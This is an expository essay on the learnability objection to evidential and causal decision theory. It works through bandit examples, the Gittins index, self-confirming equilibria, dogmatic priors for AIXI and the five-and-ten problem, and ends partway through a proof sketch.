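# The learnability objection to evidential and causal decision theory

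## The objection and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Two of its main rival rules are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). An agent who follows EDT chooses the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. An agent who follows CDT chooses the act it believes would cause the best results. Under both rules, the agent's beliefs determine its choice. The learnability objection starts from the fact that the choice also determines what the agent observes, so an agent with a false belief may never see the evidence against that belief.

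A diner believes that the restaurant on the corner is bad, so he eats elsewhere every week for years. The restaurant is in fact the best in town, but he could learn this only by eating there, and his belief keeps him away. Even if he carefully revises his opinion of his usual place after every dinner, he may remain wrong about the corner restaurant for the rest of his life.

In general terms the objection runs as follows.

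1. The agent has beliefs about how much utility to expect from each available act.
2. It performs the act that those beliefs rank highest.
3. It observes the result of that act and of no other.
4. It revises its beliefs in the light of that result only.
5. If the result is about what the agent expected, the ranking stays as it was, and the agent makes the same choice next time.
6. So an act that the agent wrongly ranks low may remain an untried option for ever, and the agent may keep the false ranking for ever.

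The conclusion needs the word "may" because the diner could learn about the restaurant without visiting, either from a friend or from the queue outside. He also tends to correct his mistake when he overrates a restaurant, since he visits it and is disappointed. The remaining problem is a false low opinion that he has no other information to correct. Garrabrant (2017) makes this point in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, writing that "untaken actions are not observable".

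None of the six steps mentions EDT or CDT. A commenter on *Open Problems Regarding Counterfactuals*, an introductory post on an AI-safety research forum, argues that the trouble with exploration arises even without an exotic decision theory, in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. That seems right. The objection counts against EDT and CDT in particular only if it shows what each theory's way of valuing acts adds to this shared difficulty, and we need the formulas to show that.

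### What the two theories compute

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it has before it observes any evidence. Updating means replacing those probabilities with ones conditional on what the agent has observed. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. A policy is a rule that fixes the next act for every possible history of acts and observations.

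*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) expresses both theories in terms of an act a, an outcome e with utility u(e), and a state s of the world that is hidden from the agent and may influence both the act and the outcome.

- EDT: choose the a that maximises Σₛ Σₑ P(s | a) · P(e | s, a) · u(e)
- CDT: choose the a that maximises Σₛ Σₑ P(s) · P(e | s, a) · u(e)

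The formulas differ in one factor. EDT uses P(s | a), which treats the agent's own act as evidence about the hidden state. CDT uses P(s), which leaves the agent's opinion of the hidden state unchanged because the act does not cause that state. The EDT sum is the act's conditional expectation, and the CDT sum is its counterfactual expectation. This version of CDT relies on causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent cuts every arrow leading into it, sets the act, and works out the effects. Other versions use sentences of the form "if I did a, then o would happen". Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, written by advocates of a third theory, uses such conditionals to distinguish EDT's probability of o on the news that a from CDT's probability that o would follow if a.

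The two sums usually rank acts in the same order, but they differ in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

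| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and utility equals money. The conditional expectation of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and that of taking both is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the EDT agent takes one box. The CDT agent assigns a probability q to the opaque box being full, and its choice does not change q. Taking one box then has a counterfactual expectation of q × $1,000,000. Taking both has an expectation $1,000 higher whatever q is, so the CDT agent takes both.

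The predictor could be much less accurate than this. With these payoffs, EDT and CDT disagree whenever its accuracy exceeds 50.05%. This supports a remark by Everitt and colleagues that a forecast slightly better than chance is enough when the stakes are high enough. They mention employers judging whether an employee is trustworthy and parents guessing what their children intend.

Philosophers disagree about which answer is correct. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. They also describe a case that counts against EDT. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting the kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is also evidence of having the parasite, so the EDT agent does not pet it.

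The learnability objection applies before that dispute arises, so it doesn't depend on which side is right. Both calculations use numbers that the puzzle stipulates. Outside the puzzle, an agent would have to learn that the predictor was right 99 times in 100, and an agent that had always taken both boxes would never have seen what happens when it takes one.

### Undefined, unconstrained or false

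Critics who say an agent "has no good beliefs" about an untried option can mean any of three things. The distinction matters because fixing one problem may not fix the others.

They may mean that the belief is undefined. The probability of o given a is usually defined as P(o and a) divided by P(a), which is undefined when P(a) is zero. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that a deterministic agent with an accurate enough description of itself and its surroundings gives probability zero to every act it will not perform. EDT then provides no value for the acts the agent needs to compare with the one it favours. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by stipulating that the agent's model gives every act some positive probability, even though the agents they study follow deterministic policies, and they concede that the model then does not match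 reality. CDT avoids the problem so long as the causal graph specifies a result for every act, because cutting the arrows does not require dividing by P(a).

A different complaint is that the belief exists but nothing constrains it. Garrabrant gives a short example that uses a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines a logical inductor as an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, treating each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm adjusts its prices over time so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profit at limited risk.

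Suppose an agent chooses between 5 and 10, with utility equal to the number it picks, and takes whichever has the higher conditional expectation according to its inductor. Garrabrant constructs an inductor in which a single trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking 10 would turn out worse than taking 5, so the agent takes 5. The trader's bets about 5 were accurate, and its bets about 10 are void because the agent didn't take 10. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. A better-informed trader couldn't profit by betting on 10, because that bet would be void too. Garrabrant built this worst case on purpose, and it leaves open how often an inductor would go wrong in this way. But it shows that an agent can satisfy a demanding standard for its beliefs and still choose badly forever.

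In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on related work, finds the same freedom in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect. The agent never takes both boxes after seeing that the large one is full, so its expectation for doing that "can be anything". A designer can make the agent take one box or two by choosing which traders start out rich.

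Finally, the belief may be constrained but false. Suppose the diner did eat at the corner restaurant once, on the worst night of a cook who has since left. His low estimate follows properly from his evidence, but it is wrong. Newcomb's problem is a harder case. An agent who always takes both boxes always finds $1,000 and an empty opaque box, and it believes that if it had left the $1,000 behind, it would have gotten nothing. That causal belief agrees with everything the agent has observed. The dispute between the two theories is almost entirely about whether such beliefs are false. A defender of CDT will say that the box was empty, so the belief is true, while a critic will point to the people who take only the opaque box and leave with a million dollars.

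### One decision or many

A diner who skips the corner restaurant on his last night in town loses one good dinner. Given his beliefs, it is hard to see what rule of choice would have led him to eat there, and few would call him irrational. The objection has force when the choice is repeated, because the losses add up over a thousand dinners and, more importantly, the diner has time to learn that the restaurant is good.

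The strength of the objection then depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. A short-sighted agent compares acts only by what they yield in the present round. If the diner chooses each evening only by where he will eat best that night, he will never go to the corner restaurant. An agent who also weighs later rounds will count the value of information, meaning the expected gain in later decisions from what an act would reveal, and may go once for that reason. So the six steps describe the short-sighted agent more accurately than the patient one, who has a motive to experiment. But even a very patient agent won't experiment if it has a dogmatic prior, meaning that it expects disaster from any departure from its usual course.

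A short-sighted aim doesn't rule out experiments, so the distinction is less sharp than it looks. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives agents the aim of earning the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the consequences for later rounds. Its standard for agents also requires them to keep testing rival hypotheses about how to act, whether or not they expect a test to increase their reward.

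A series of decisions also makes EDT ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues show that an evidential agent facing several decisions can condition on its next act alone or on its whole remaining policy. The two methods agree when only one decision is left but can differ when more remain. CDT has only one natural extension to sequential decisions.

### Why a theory of choice should answer for learning

The classical theories take beliefs as given. Everitt and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent's model is accurate in the ways that matter, because their subject is planning and not poor modelling. A defender of EDT or CDT can argue that the theory of knowledge covers what to believe and decision theory covers only what to do given those beliefs, so false beliefs are not a fault in decision theory. This division works well when the agent's actions don't affect what evidence it receives. It fails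 for the diner, because his choice of restaurant determines which evidence he will ever have, and his decision rule is therefore part of the reason his belief stays false. EDT has a further gap. Oesterheld and colleagues report that they know of no formal account in the decision theory literature of how to assign the conditional probabilities that EDT needs in Newcomblike problems. Since EDT ranks acts by these probabilities, it is at least incomplete without such an account.

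Demski describes the alternative as a move from "static" to "dynamic" frameworks. He has since withdrawn his support for the main proposal of that post, but he still endorses most of its particular observations. A static framework requires a perfect answer to one fixed situation, while a dynamic framework evaluates an agent by how it improves. The static test of a gambler's rationality is whether they ever accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The dynamic counterpart is a regret bound, which allows some losses but limits how large their total can grow. Similarly, probability theory is static and logical induction is dynamic. Oesterheld and colleagues take a dynamic approach when they say that a rational agent betting on remote binary digits of π need not offer even odds at first, as long as it converges to them.

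Demski applies this to beliefs about what an act would lead to. He argues that it makes no sense to demand good beliefs in any single situation, since the agent may not know how to reason about it, but that we can demand that the agent correct its errors once observed consequences predictably differ from what it expected. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he adds that only guarantees of this kind would entitle anyone to trust counterfactual reasoning.

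As it stands, though, that demand is too weak to show that the diner is at fault. It covers only errors that show up in observed consequences, and an untried option has none. An agent who always takes 5 expects 5 and gets 5. To find fault with it, we have to compare its rewards with those of an agent who knew from the start what each act yields. By that measure it falls short by 5 in every round, so its average shortfall never shrinks. An agent who took 5 once, then tried 10 and stayed with it, would fall short by 5 only in the first round, so its average shortfall after n rounds would be 5/n.

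A class of possible environments is "learnable" if some agent eventually does nearly as well in each of them as an agent who knew from the beginning which one it was in. Some classes are too hard for any agent to learn. For example, trying 10 might be a trap, meaning that the agent could never recover the utility it lost by trying it. An agent that avoids 10 may then miss the better option forever, while an agent that tries it may fall into the trap.

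## How a false belief about an untried option survives

Suppose an agent faces the same two options in every round. The safe option always pays 0.5. The unknown option is either good, in which case it pays 0.8 every round, or bad, in which case it always pays nothing. A single trial reveals which. The agent assigns probability p to the unknown option being good. If it is good, how low must p be for the agent never to try it?

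EDT and CDT give the same answer in this example because choosing the unknown option is no evidence about whether it is good. Nobody has predicted the agent's choice, and nothing else links that choice to the option's quality. Formally, P(s | a) equals P(s), and the conditional and counterfactual expectations coincide. Any problem in this example therefore affects every agent that maximises expected utility.

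### What a trial is worth

The agent weighs later rewards by a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward n rounds away counts γⁿ times as much as a reward now, so an agent with γ = 0 cares only about the present round, while an agent with γ = 0.99 is very patient. A reward r in every round from now on is worth r(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r/(1 − γ).

An agent that never tries the unknown option gets 0.5/(1 − γ). An agent that tries it now has probability p of finding it good and keeping it, which is worth 0.8/(1 − γ). Otherwise it gets nothing this round and goes back to the safe option, which is worth 0.5γ/(1 − γ). Trying is better when

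p · 0.8/(1 − γ) + (1 − p) · 0.5γ/(1 − γ) > 0.5/(1 − γ).

Multiplying by 1 − γ and collecting the terms in p gives p(0.8 − 0.5γ) > 0.5(1 − γ), or

p > 0.5(1 − γ)/(0.8 − 0.5γ).

The agent will try the option only if p is above 0.625 when γ = 0, about 0.143 when γ = 0.9, and about 0.016 when γ = 0.99. The threshold falls towards zero as γ approaches 1, so for any p above zero, a patient enough agent would try the option.

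The same inequality can be rearranged to show what the agent gives up and what it buys:

p · 0.3γ/(1 − γ) > 0.5 − 0.8p.

The right-hand side is the reward the agent expects to lose this round by trying the new option. The left-hand side is the value of information, since with probability p the agent will learn something that earns it an extra 0.3 in every later round. If p is 0.2 and γ is 0.9, the expected loss is 0.34 and the information is worth 0.54, so the agent tries the new option. If p is 0.1 instead, the expected loss is 0.42 and the information is worth only 0.27, so the agent stays with the safe option.

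The agent will keep choosing the safe option. That option pays 0.5, as the agent expects, whether the unknown option is good or a dud, so the payments are no evidence either way and p remains 0.1. The agent therefore makes the same calculation in the next round and gets the same result. If the unknown option is good, the agent gets 0.3 less per round than it could for the rest of its life.

### When the bad case is a trap

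Now suppose the bad case is a trap. If the unknown option turns out badly, it pays 0 and the agent can never leave it. The second term on the left of the first inequality disappears, because there is no safe option to return to:

p · 0.8/(1 − γ) > 0.5/(1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) cancels, leaving p > 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for every γ.

| Discount factor γ | Tries if the bad case is a dud and p exceeds | Tries if the bad case is a trap and p exceeds |
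|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.143 | 0.625 |
| 0.99 | 0.016 | 0.625 |

In the original example, a patient agent found the trial attractive because it could go back if the option turned out to be bad. An agent caught in a trap has no choices left, so learning that the option is bad doesn't help it. A more patient agent expects a larger gain if the option is good and a proportionally larger loss if it is a trap, so more patience can lead it to try an option it is merely unsure about, but not one it avoids for fear of a trap.

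Most agents would give some probability to both kinds of bad case. Let g be the probability that the option is good and t the probability that it is a trap, with the remaining probability on a harmless dud. The agent then tries the option when 0.8g + 0.5γ(1 − g − t) > 0.5. As γ approaches 1, this becomes 0.3g > 0.5t, or t < 0.6g. Even a very small t can therefore deter the agent if g is also small. For example, an agent that gives a 1% probability to the option being good and 1% to it being a trap will not try it, however patient the agent is.

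### Optimal learners that stop too soon

In these examples one trial settles everything. Results are usually noisier, and then an agent that does experiment may be unlucky and stop too early. The classic result comes from the economist Michael Rothschild, whose *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) treated a seller's prices as the arms of a slot machine with unknown average payouts. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) describe it in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, he asked whether a seller who follows the optimal policy is certain to learn the full truth about demand eventually. For a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and discounts future profit, the answer is in general no. With positive probability the seller settles on the worse price and never leaves it.

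A small change to the running example shows why. Let the good option pay 1 in 80% of rounds and 0 in the others, so that its average is still 0.8, and let the dud always pay 0. A payment of 1 now proves that the option is good, but a 0 is ambiguous. Take an agent with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.4. For this agent the safe option is worth 5 in total and an option known to be good is worth 8. One more trial, with a return to the safe option if it pays 0, is worthwhile when

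0.8p(1 + 0.9 · 8) + (1 − 0.8p) · 0.9 · 5 > 5,

which comes to p > 0.169. The agent starts above that line, so it tries. If it gets a 0, Bayes' rule takes p down to 0.08/0.68, or about 0.118, and the agent goes back to the safe option for good. When the option really is good, this happens 20% of the time.

A more patient agent makes this mistake less often but can still make it. With γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 0.020, and three zeros in a row push the agent's belief below it. A good option produces such a run 0.8% of the time. For any γ below 1 the threshold is above zero, so a long enough run of zeros will push the belief below it. Harrison and colleagues therefore call the discounting "crucial" to this kind of result. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) extended the result to a general class of bandit problems, where discounting is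 again the cause.

All of this can happen even when the agent plans optimally. For bandits whose arms are independent of one another, a theorem by Gittins and Jones describes optimal play exactly. *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994) calls it perhaps the most powerful result in the field. Each arm has an index, which can be thought of as the steady safe payment that would be as attractive as having the arm available, and the optimal agent always plays the arm with the highest index. In the original example, where one trial settles the matter, the unknown option's index is 0.8p/(1 − γ(1 − p)). At γ = 0.9, that is 0.57 when p is 0.2 and 0.42 when p is 0.1. The safe option's index is 0.5, so the agent tries the unknown option in the first case but not in the second. An arm's index changes only when the agent plays that arm, so once it falls below a constant safe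 payment, it stays below.

Learning can also stop while the agent is still unsure. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller doesn't know whether the probability of a sale at price x is 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so a seller who charges 1 learns nothing from whether the customer buys. A seller who maximises expected profit from the next customer alone will charge exactly 1 when it gives probability 2/3 to the second formula. It then keeps charging 1 forever, although the best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second. This loses the seller 6% to 8% of its profit, depending on which formula is true. Harrison and colleagues prove that prices can converge to such an uninformative point under this short-sighted policy. They credit Andrew McLennan with showing in 1984 that a seller who prices optimally while discounting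 future profits can end up at one too.

### The same structure in games

In games, the untested belief is often about what another player would do. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about how the others play, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the game is played this way. Beliefs about situations that never come up may be wrong, and they can survive however often the game is repeated, because no player observes anything that contradicts them.

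The running example becomes a game if we replace the unknown option with a person. A craftsman can work alone for 0.5 a round or propose a partnership to a neighbour, who can honour it, leaving the craftsman with 0.8, or cheat, leaving him with 0. The neighbour would honour it, but the craftsman expects to be cheated, so he works alone and never finds out. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because in a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response to what the others would actually do, including in situations that never arise. An observer could not distinguish it from a Nash equilibrium, because the history would be the same if the neighbour really would cheat.

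Economists have therefore asked when the visible play in a self-confirming equilibrium must match that of some Nash equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg offered a theorem with sufficient conditions, one of which they called consistency. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample and proved an alternative theorem that replaced consistency with a different condition. The counterexample shows that mistaken beliefs about untried moves can affect visible behaviour in more games than the original theorem allowed.

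Fudenberg and Levine (2008) later compared these beliefs with mistakes that correct themselves. They discuss the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns observed under one policy may not hold under a new one. A government that misjudges how people will respond to a new policy may adopt it and then learn from the results that it was wrong. In a bad self-confirming equilibrium, the mistaken belief leads players to choose actions that produce no evidence against it, and they get out only by experimenting enough with other actions.

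A recent guarantee for learning agents has a similar limit. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study Bayesian agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. If an agent's hypotheses include the truth about the whole system, its predictions converge to the truth, and the agents come to play approximately what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then a best response to that agent's own beliefs. The paper also defines an objective counterpart, in which the agents respond to the true similarities between them, but its convergence guarantee is for the subjective version. (These agents treat their own acts as evidence, which brings in problems that the craftsman doesn't have.)

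### Dogmatic priors

Even a very open-minded agent can keep a false belief about an untried option. The most open-minded agent in the literature is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 as an ideal for artificial intelligence. AIXI is a Bayesian agent whose prior gives positive probability to every computable environment, that is, every environment a computer program could simulate. It picks the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run AIXI, but if it fails in a computable environment, the reason cannot be that it ruled that environment out.

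Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually perform as well as possible, on average, in every computable environment. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, disproved this and extended the result to agents with any fixed prior. The proof relies on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring. This surprised people, because the usual view was that Bayesian agents balance exploration against immediate reward in a principled way. Rothschild had already shown, with his example of the seller, that an agent can do this and still not discover the truth.

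*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) goes further and shows how much of AIXI's behaviour its prior can dictate. The prior depends on a choice of universal Turing machine, which is roughly the programming language used to describe environments, and it gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. This choice matters little for an agent that only predicts a sequence of data, because changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that no similar bound holds for an agent that acts.

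Their construction of a dogmatic prior goes like this.

1. Take any computable policy π, for instance "always choose the safe option". Take any prior of the AIXI kind and call its overall prediction of what will happen ξ.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν pays 0 from then on. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
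3. Choose a small positive number ε and form a new prior with weight 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ. It still gives every computable environment some positive probability.
4. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no observation favours either. The agent's probability for ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) forever.
5. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so on a scale where 1 means the highest reward forever, departing from π is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 otherwise. Its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
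6. So the agent follows π as long as it expects π to yield more than ε.

In the running example, let π be "always choose the safe option", which yields 0.5, and let ε be 0.25. The agent then gives ν a probability of 0.8, so it expects at most 0.2 from departing from π, even if the unknown option would give the highest possible reward everywhere outside hell. A probability just above 0.5 for ν would be enough to keep the agent at π. The belief has to be extremely dogmatic only when the policy it sustains yields almost nothing.

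Giving some probability to the truth does little to help the agent here, even though it updates perfectly. The trap hypothesis and the truth make the same predictions about everything the agent ever observes, so updating never changes their relative probability.

On a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a positive average reward. If the task is to predict bits, with a reward for each correct one, AIXI can follow a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random. For any computable policy π, there is a prior under which AIXI performs almost exactly the same as π in every environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof and shows that the construction does not depend on one peculiar environment. Its prior pairs every environment with a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows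 π but sends it to hell if it departs from π, and gives the twin much more weight.

Leike and Hutter also identify two exceptions to the result. The Bayesian agent does eventually perform optimally in environments where it can always get from any state to any other, provided that its effective horizon, roughly how far ahead it looks, grows without limit. This fits the arithmetic above, since there are no traps and the agent's growing patience drives the threshold towards zero. The other exception is an agent that predicts bits and cares only about its next reward, which they describe as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". This second exception doesn't help the diner, because an agent that guesses 0 and earns nothing knows that 1 would have earned the reward, whereas a diner who has a bad dinner at one restaurant learns nothing about the restaurant on the corner.

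### Optimal by its own prior

A Bayesian can reply that in all of these cases the agent did the best it could by its own beliefs. If it gives probability 0.8 to a world that punishes any departure from the safe option forever, it would be foolish to depart, and any fault is in the prior. *Musings on Exploration*, a post on an online forum, makes the closely related point that, by AIXI's own probabilities, its policy has a higher expected utility than the same policy with extra exploration added.

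Some agents that miss a good option forever have no defect even in their priors, which makes the reply stronger than it may look. Suppose a thousand agents with γ = 0.9 each face a different unknown option, which is either good or a harmless dud. Each agent gives its option a probability of 0.1 of being good, and 100 of the options are in fact good. None of the agents tries its option. The 100 agents with good options lose 0.3 a round forever, yet their beliefs are as accurate as their information allows. If all thousand had tried, their average total would have been 0.1 · 8 + 0.9 · 4.5 = 4.85, which is less than the 5 they get by not trying. A critic who calls these agents irrational has to reject their discounting. A critic who counts a reward in the distant future as much as one today will want them to try, since a trial loses at most 0.5 once, while missing a good option loses 0.3 every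 round.

Requiring an agent to eventually perform well everywhere also has drawbacks. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers asymptotic optimality, which requires only that an agent eventually do as well as is possible from wherever it has ended up. Even this modest standard "dooms an agent" if traps exist, because meeting it takes so much exploration. The paper contrasts this with a Bayesian agent whose discount factor is 0.9. The Bayesian agent explores early on, but if it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing, a later success becomes so unlikely that exploring again isn't worth the reward it would forgo. Leike and Hutter raise a similar worry that an agent can achieve asymptotic optimality by entering a trap, where doing the best it can is easy.

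A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* adds that whether a choice counts as falling into a trap depends on how we describe the agent's uncertainty. If action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B leads to each with probability 50%, A is the better gamble. But we can also describe the situation as uncertainty between several deterministic worlds, in some of which A leads to hell for certain. Compared with an agent that knew which world it was in, one that chose A may have lost everything. The agent's probabilities and choice are the same under both descriptions. The commenter concludes that we can't realistically build an agent that handles every trap, but we can aim for one that is optimal by our own current beliefs.

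I think this defence justifies the agent's choice, but it involves two large concessions. The first is that an agent can be optimal by its own prior while behaving in almost any way. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the 2020 paper, a participant who favours the Bayesian agent grants that how much it explores "all depends on its prior" and that almost every policy is optimal for some prior. Leike and Hutter's results include a prior for which doing nothing is nearly the best policy, so the advice to maximise expected utility does not by itself rule out doing nothing forever.

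The defender who blames the prior must also concede that experience may not correct a bad one. An agent that only predicts receives the same data whatever it believes, so in Hutter's framework a bad prior causes only a limited number of errors. For AIXI, which also acts, the corresponding guarantee covers only the policy it follows. Its estimate of what that policy will yield converges to the truth, but its estimates for other actions may stay wrong forever. The defender therefore has to say which priors are acceptable, and cannot rely on the agent's later observations to correct a bad prior.

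The obvious candidate is a preference for simple hypotheses. *Musings on Exploration* argues that a world with a spurious trap needs an extra law that applies only to one action, and that a simplicity prior makes such a world less probable with each extra bit needed to describe it. The trap hypothesis must also agree with the trap-free world in every observation the agent could make short of taking the action, or the agent could safely rule it out. A simplicity prior could be enough in the running example. A very patient agent avoids the unknown option only if t is at least about 0.6g, so a trap hypothesis one bit longer than the hypothesis that the option is good, and therefore half as probable, would not stop it. But this depends on the relative length of the two hypotheses, and the good one may need extra laws too.

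Simplicity also has to be measured in some language, which brings back the problem Leike and Hutter started from. They call the machines behind their bad priors unnatural, but report that the best-known attempt to define a natural one failed. One could require that the chosen machine and an ordinary one each be able to simulate the other with a short program. The dogmatic machine does well on this test. With ε at one in a thousand, it needs at most ten extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine, and the ordinary machine can simulate it with a short program when π and ε are simple to describe. To apply the test, we also have to pick an ordinary machine first, which is the choice the test was supposed to justify.

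## Evidential agents and acts they are sure they will not perform

The diner stays away from the corner restaurant because he lacks information about it. An EDT agent can misjudge an option even when it knows exactly what the option pays. This happens because of how EDT computes an act's conditional expectation:

Σₒ u(o) · P(o and a) / P(a).

For an act that the agent is certain it will not perform, every term is 0/0.

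### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can choose either a $5 note or a $10 note. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. What should it expect from taking the $10?

If an agent is sure it will not take the $10, the laws of probability do not require it to expect $10 from taking it. For an outcome o and an act a, they require only that P(o and a) = P(o | a) · P(a). When P(a) is zero, both sides are zero whatever the value of P(o | a), so the agent may expect 10, 0 or minus a million from taking the $10.

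An agent that is certain it will take the $5 can, because of that certainty, permissibly expect 0 from taking the $10. Expecting 0 leads it to take the $5, which confirms its certainty, and nothing it observes contradicts its beliefs. If it had expected 10, it would have taken the $10, and its certainty would have been mistaken.

Knowing what the note is worth isn't enough for the agent to avoid this. The agent knows that if it takes the $10, it gets $10. But in ordinary logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so an agent that is certain it won't take the $10 is equally certain of the sentence "if I take the $10, I get nothing". To prefer one sentence to the other, it needs a different kind of "if", and conditional probability doesn't provide one when the condition has probability zero.

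The agent avoids this bad outcome if it gives taking the $10 any positive probability, even one in a billion. All of that probability belongs to cases in which it gets $10, so the ratio is exactly 10 and the agent takes the $10. Uncertainty does not correct the diner's mistake in this way, because he learns nothing about the restaurant by admitting that he might go there. A tiny amount of uncertainty would solve the five-and-ten problem if the agent calculated its probabilities exactly, and if its reasons for possibly taking the $10 had nothing to do with how well things would then go.

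### Small probabilities magnify errors

Agents with limited time have to estimate probabilities even for questions whose answers follow from logic alone. Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) gives the example of a bet on whether the number on a licence plate, 7614829, is prime. A passer-by who can rule out only the divisors 2, 3 and 5 can reasonably put the probability at about 22%, although the number is not prime (it equals 271 × 28,099). Kosoy calls an efficient algorithm for such estimates optimal if no other efficient algorithm has a noticeably smaller average squared error.

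An agent can estimate the probability of one thing given another by estimating the probability of both together and dividing by the probability of the condition, or it can estimate directly from cases where the condition holds. Kosoy proves that the ratio of two optimal estimates is an optimal estimate of the conditional probability, provided that the condition is not too improbable. *Musings on Exploration* treats this proviso as a warning for evidential agents, because dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in the joint estimate.

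Suppose the $10 has utility 1 and the $5 has utility 0.5. To evaluate taking the $10, the agent estimates the probability-weighted utility of the cases in which it does so, then divides this joint estimate by P(act), the probability that it takes the $10. An error of δ in the joint estimate becomes an error of δ/P(act) in the conditional expectation. If δ = 0.0005 and the agent knows P(act) exactly, the results are as follows.

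| Probability of taking the $10 | Error in its conditional expectation | Lowest value the agent may assign it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |

At a probability of 0.001, an error this small can make the $10 appear to be worth only $5, and at any lower probability it can reverse the ranking. The agent then takes the $5, becomes more confident that it always will, and divides by an even smaller probability next time.

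Only underestimates last, as with the diner's opinions of restaurants.

How serious this is depends on the kind of error. The table assumes that δ stays constant as the act becomes less probable. If the joint estimate is instead always within 5% of its true value, the ratio is within 5% too, however improbable the act. Kosoy's theorem doesn't show which case holds, because it guarantees good estimates when the condition is probable enough but doesn't prove that they must be bad otherwise.

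An agent can avoid the division by estimating the conditional expectation directly, but this requires cases in which it performed the act. After 10,000 rounds, an agent that performs an act half the time has about 5,000 observations of it. An agent that performs it one time in a thousand has about 10, and the typical error in its average is about 22 times as large as the first agent's.

### Deviation as bad news

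An agent that conditions on its acts needs probabilities for them, so it has to predict its own behaviour. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines variants of AIXI that predict their own actions as well as their observations. AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes its own behaviour correctly. The paper finds it hard to guarantee anything useful about the sequence of actions, and analyses the worst case, as if an adversary had chosen the actions.

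An evidential agent may not do better even with an accurate model of itself. Meulemans and colleagues give their self-predicting agents such a model, call them "embedded", and let them choose in the evidential way. They prove in Proposition 4.29 that, for any environment and any deterministic policies for the agents in it, there are beliefs that agree perfectly with everything each agent observes and under which every agent's policy is its best response.

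The proof constructs the beliefs. We can illustrate the proof with the earlier choice between a safe option that yields 0.5 per round and an unknown option that actually yields 0.8.

1. Let π be the policy "always choose the safe option", and let μ be the true probabilities of everything that happens when the agent follows π. Since π is deterministic, μ gives probability zero to any departure from it.
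2. Let λ be a world in which actions and observations are random until the agent first departs from π. After that the reward is 0 forever.
3. Let κ be a world in which everything is random throughout. It is there to give every possible history some probability.
4. Mix the three with weights 1 − ε − ε² on μ, ε on λ and ε² on κ, and let ε shrink to zero.
5. While the agent follows π, μ outweighs the other two. In the limit, the agent's predictions are exactly right.
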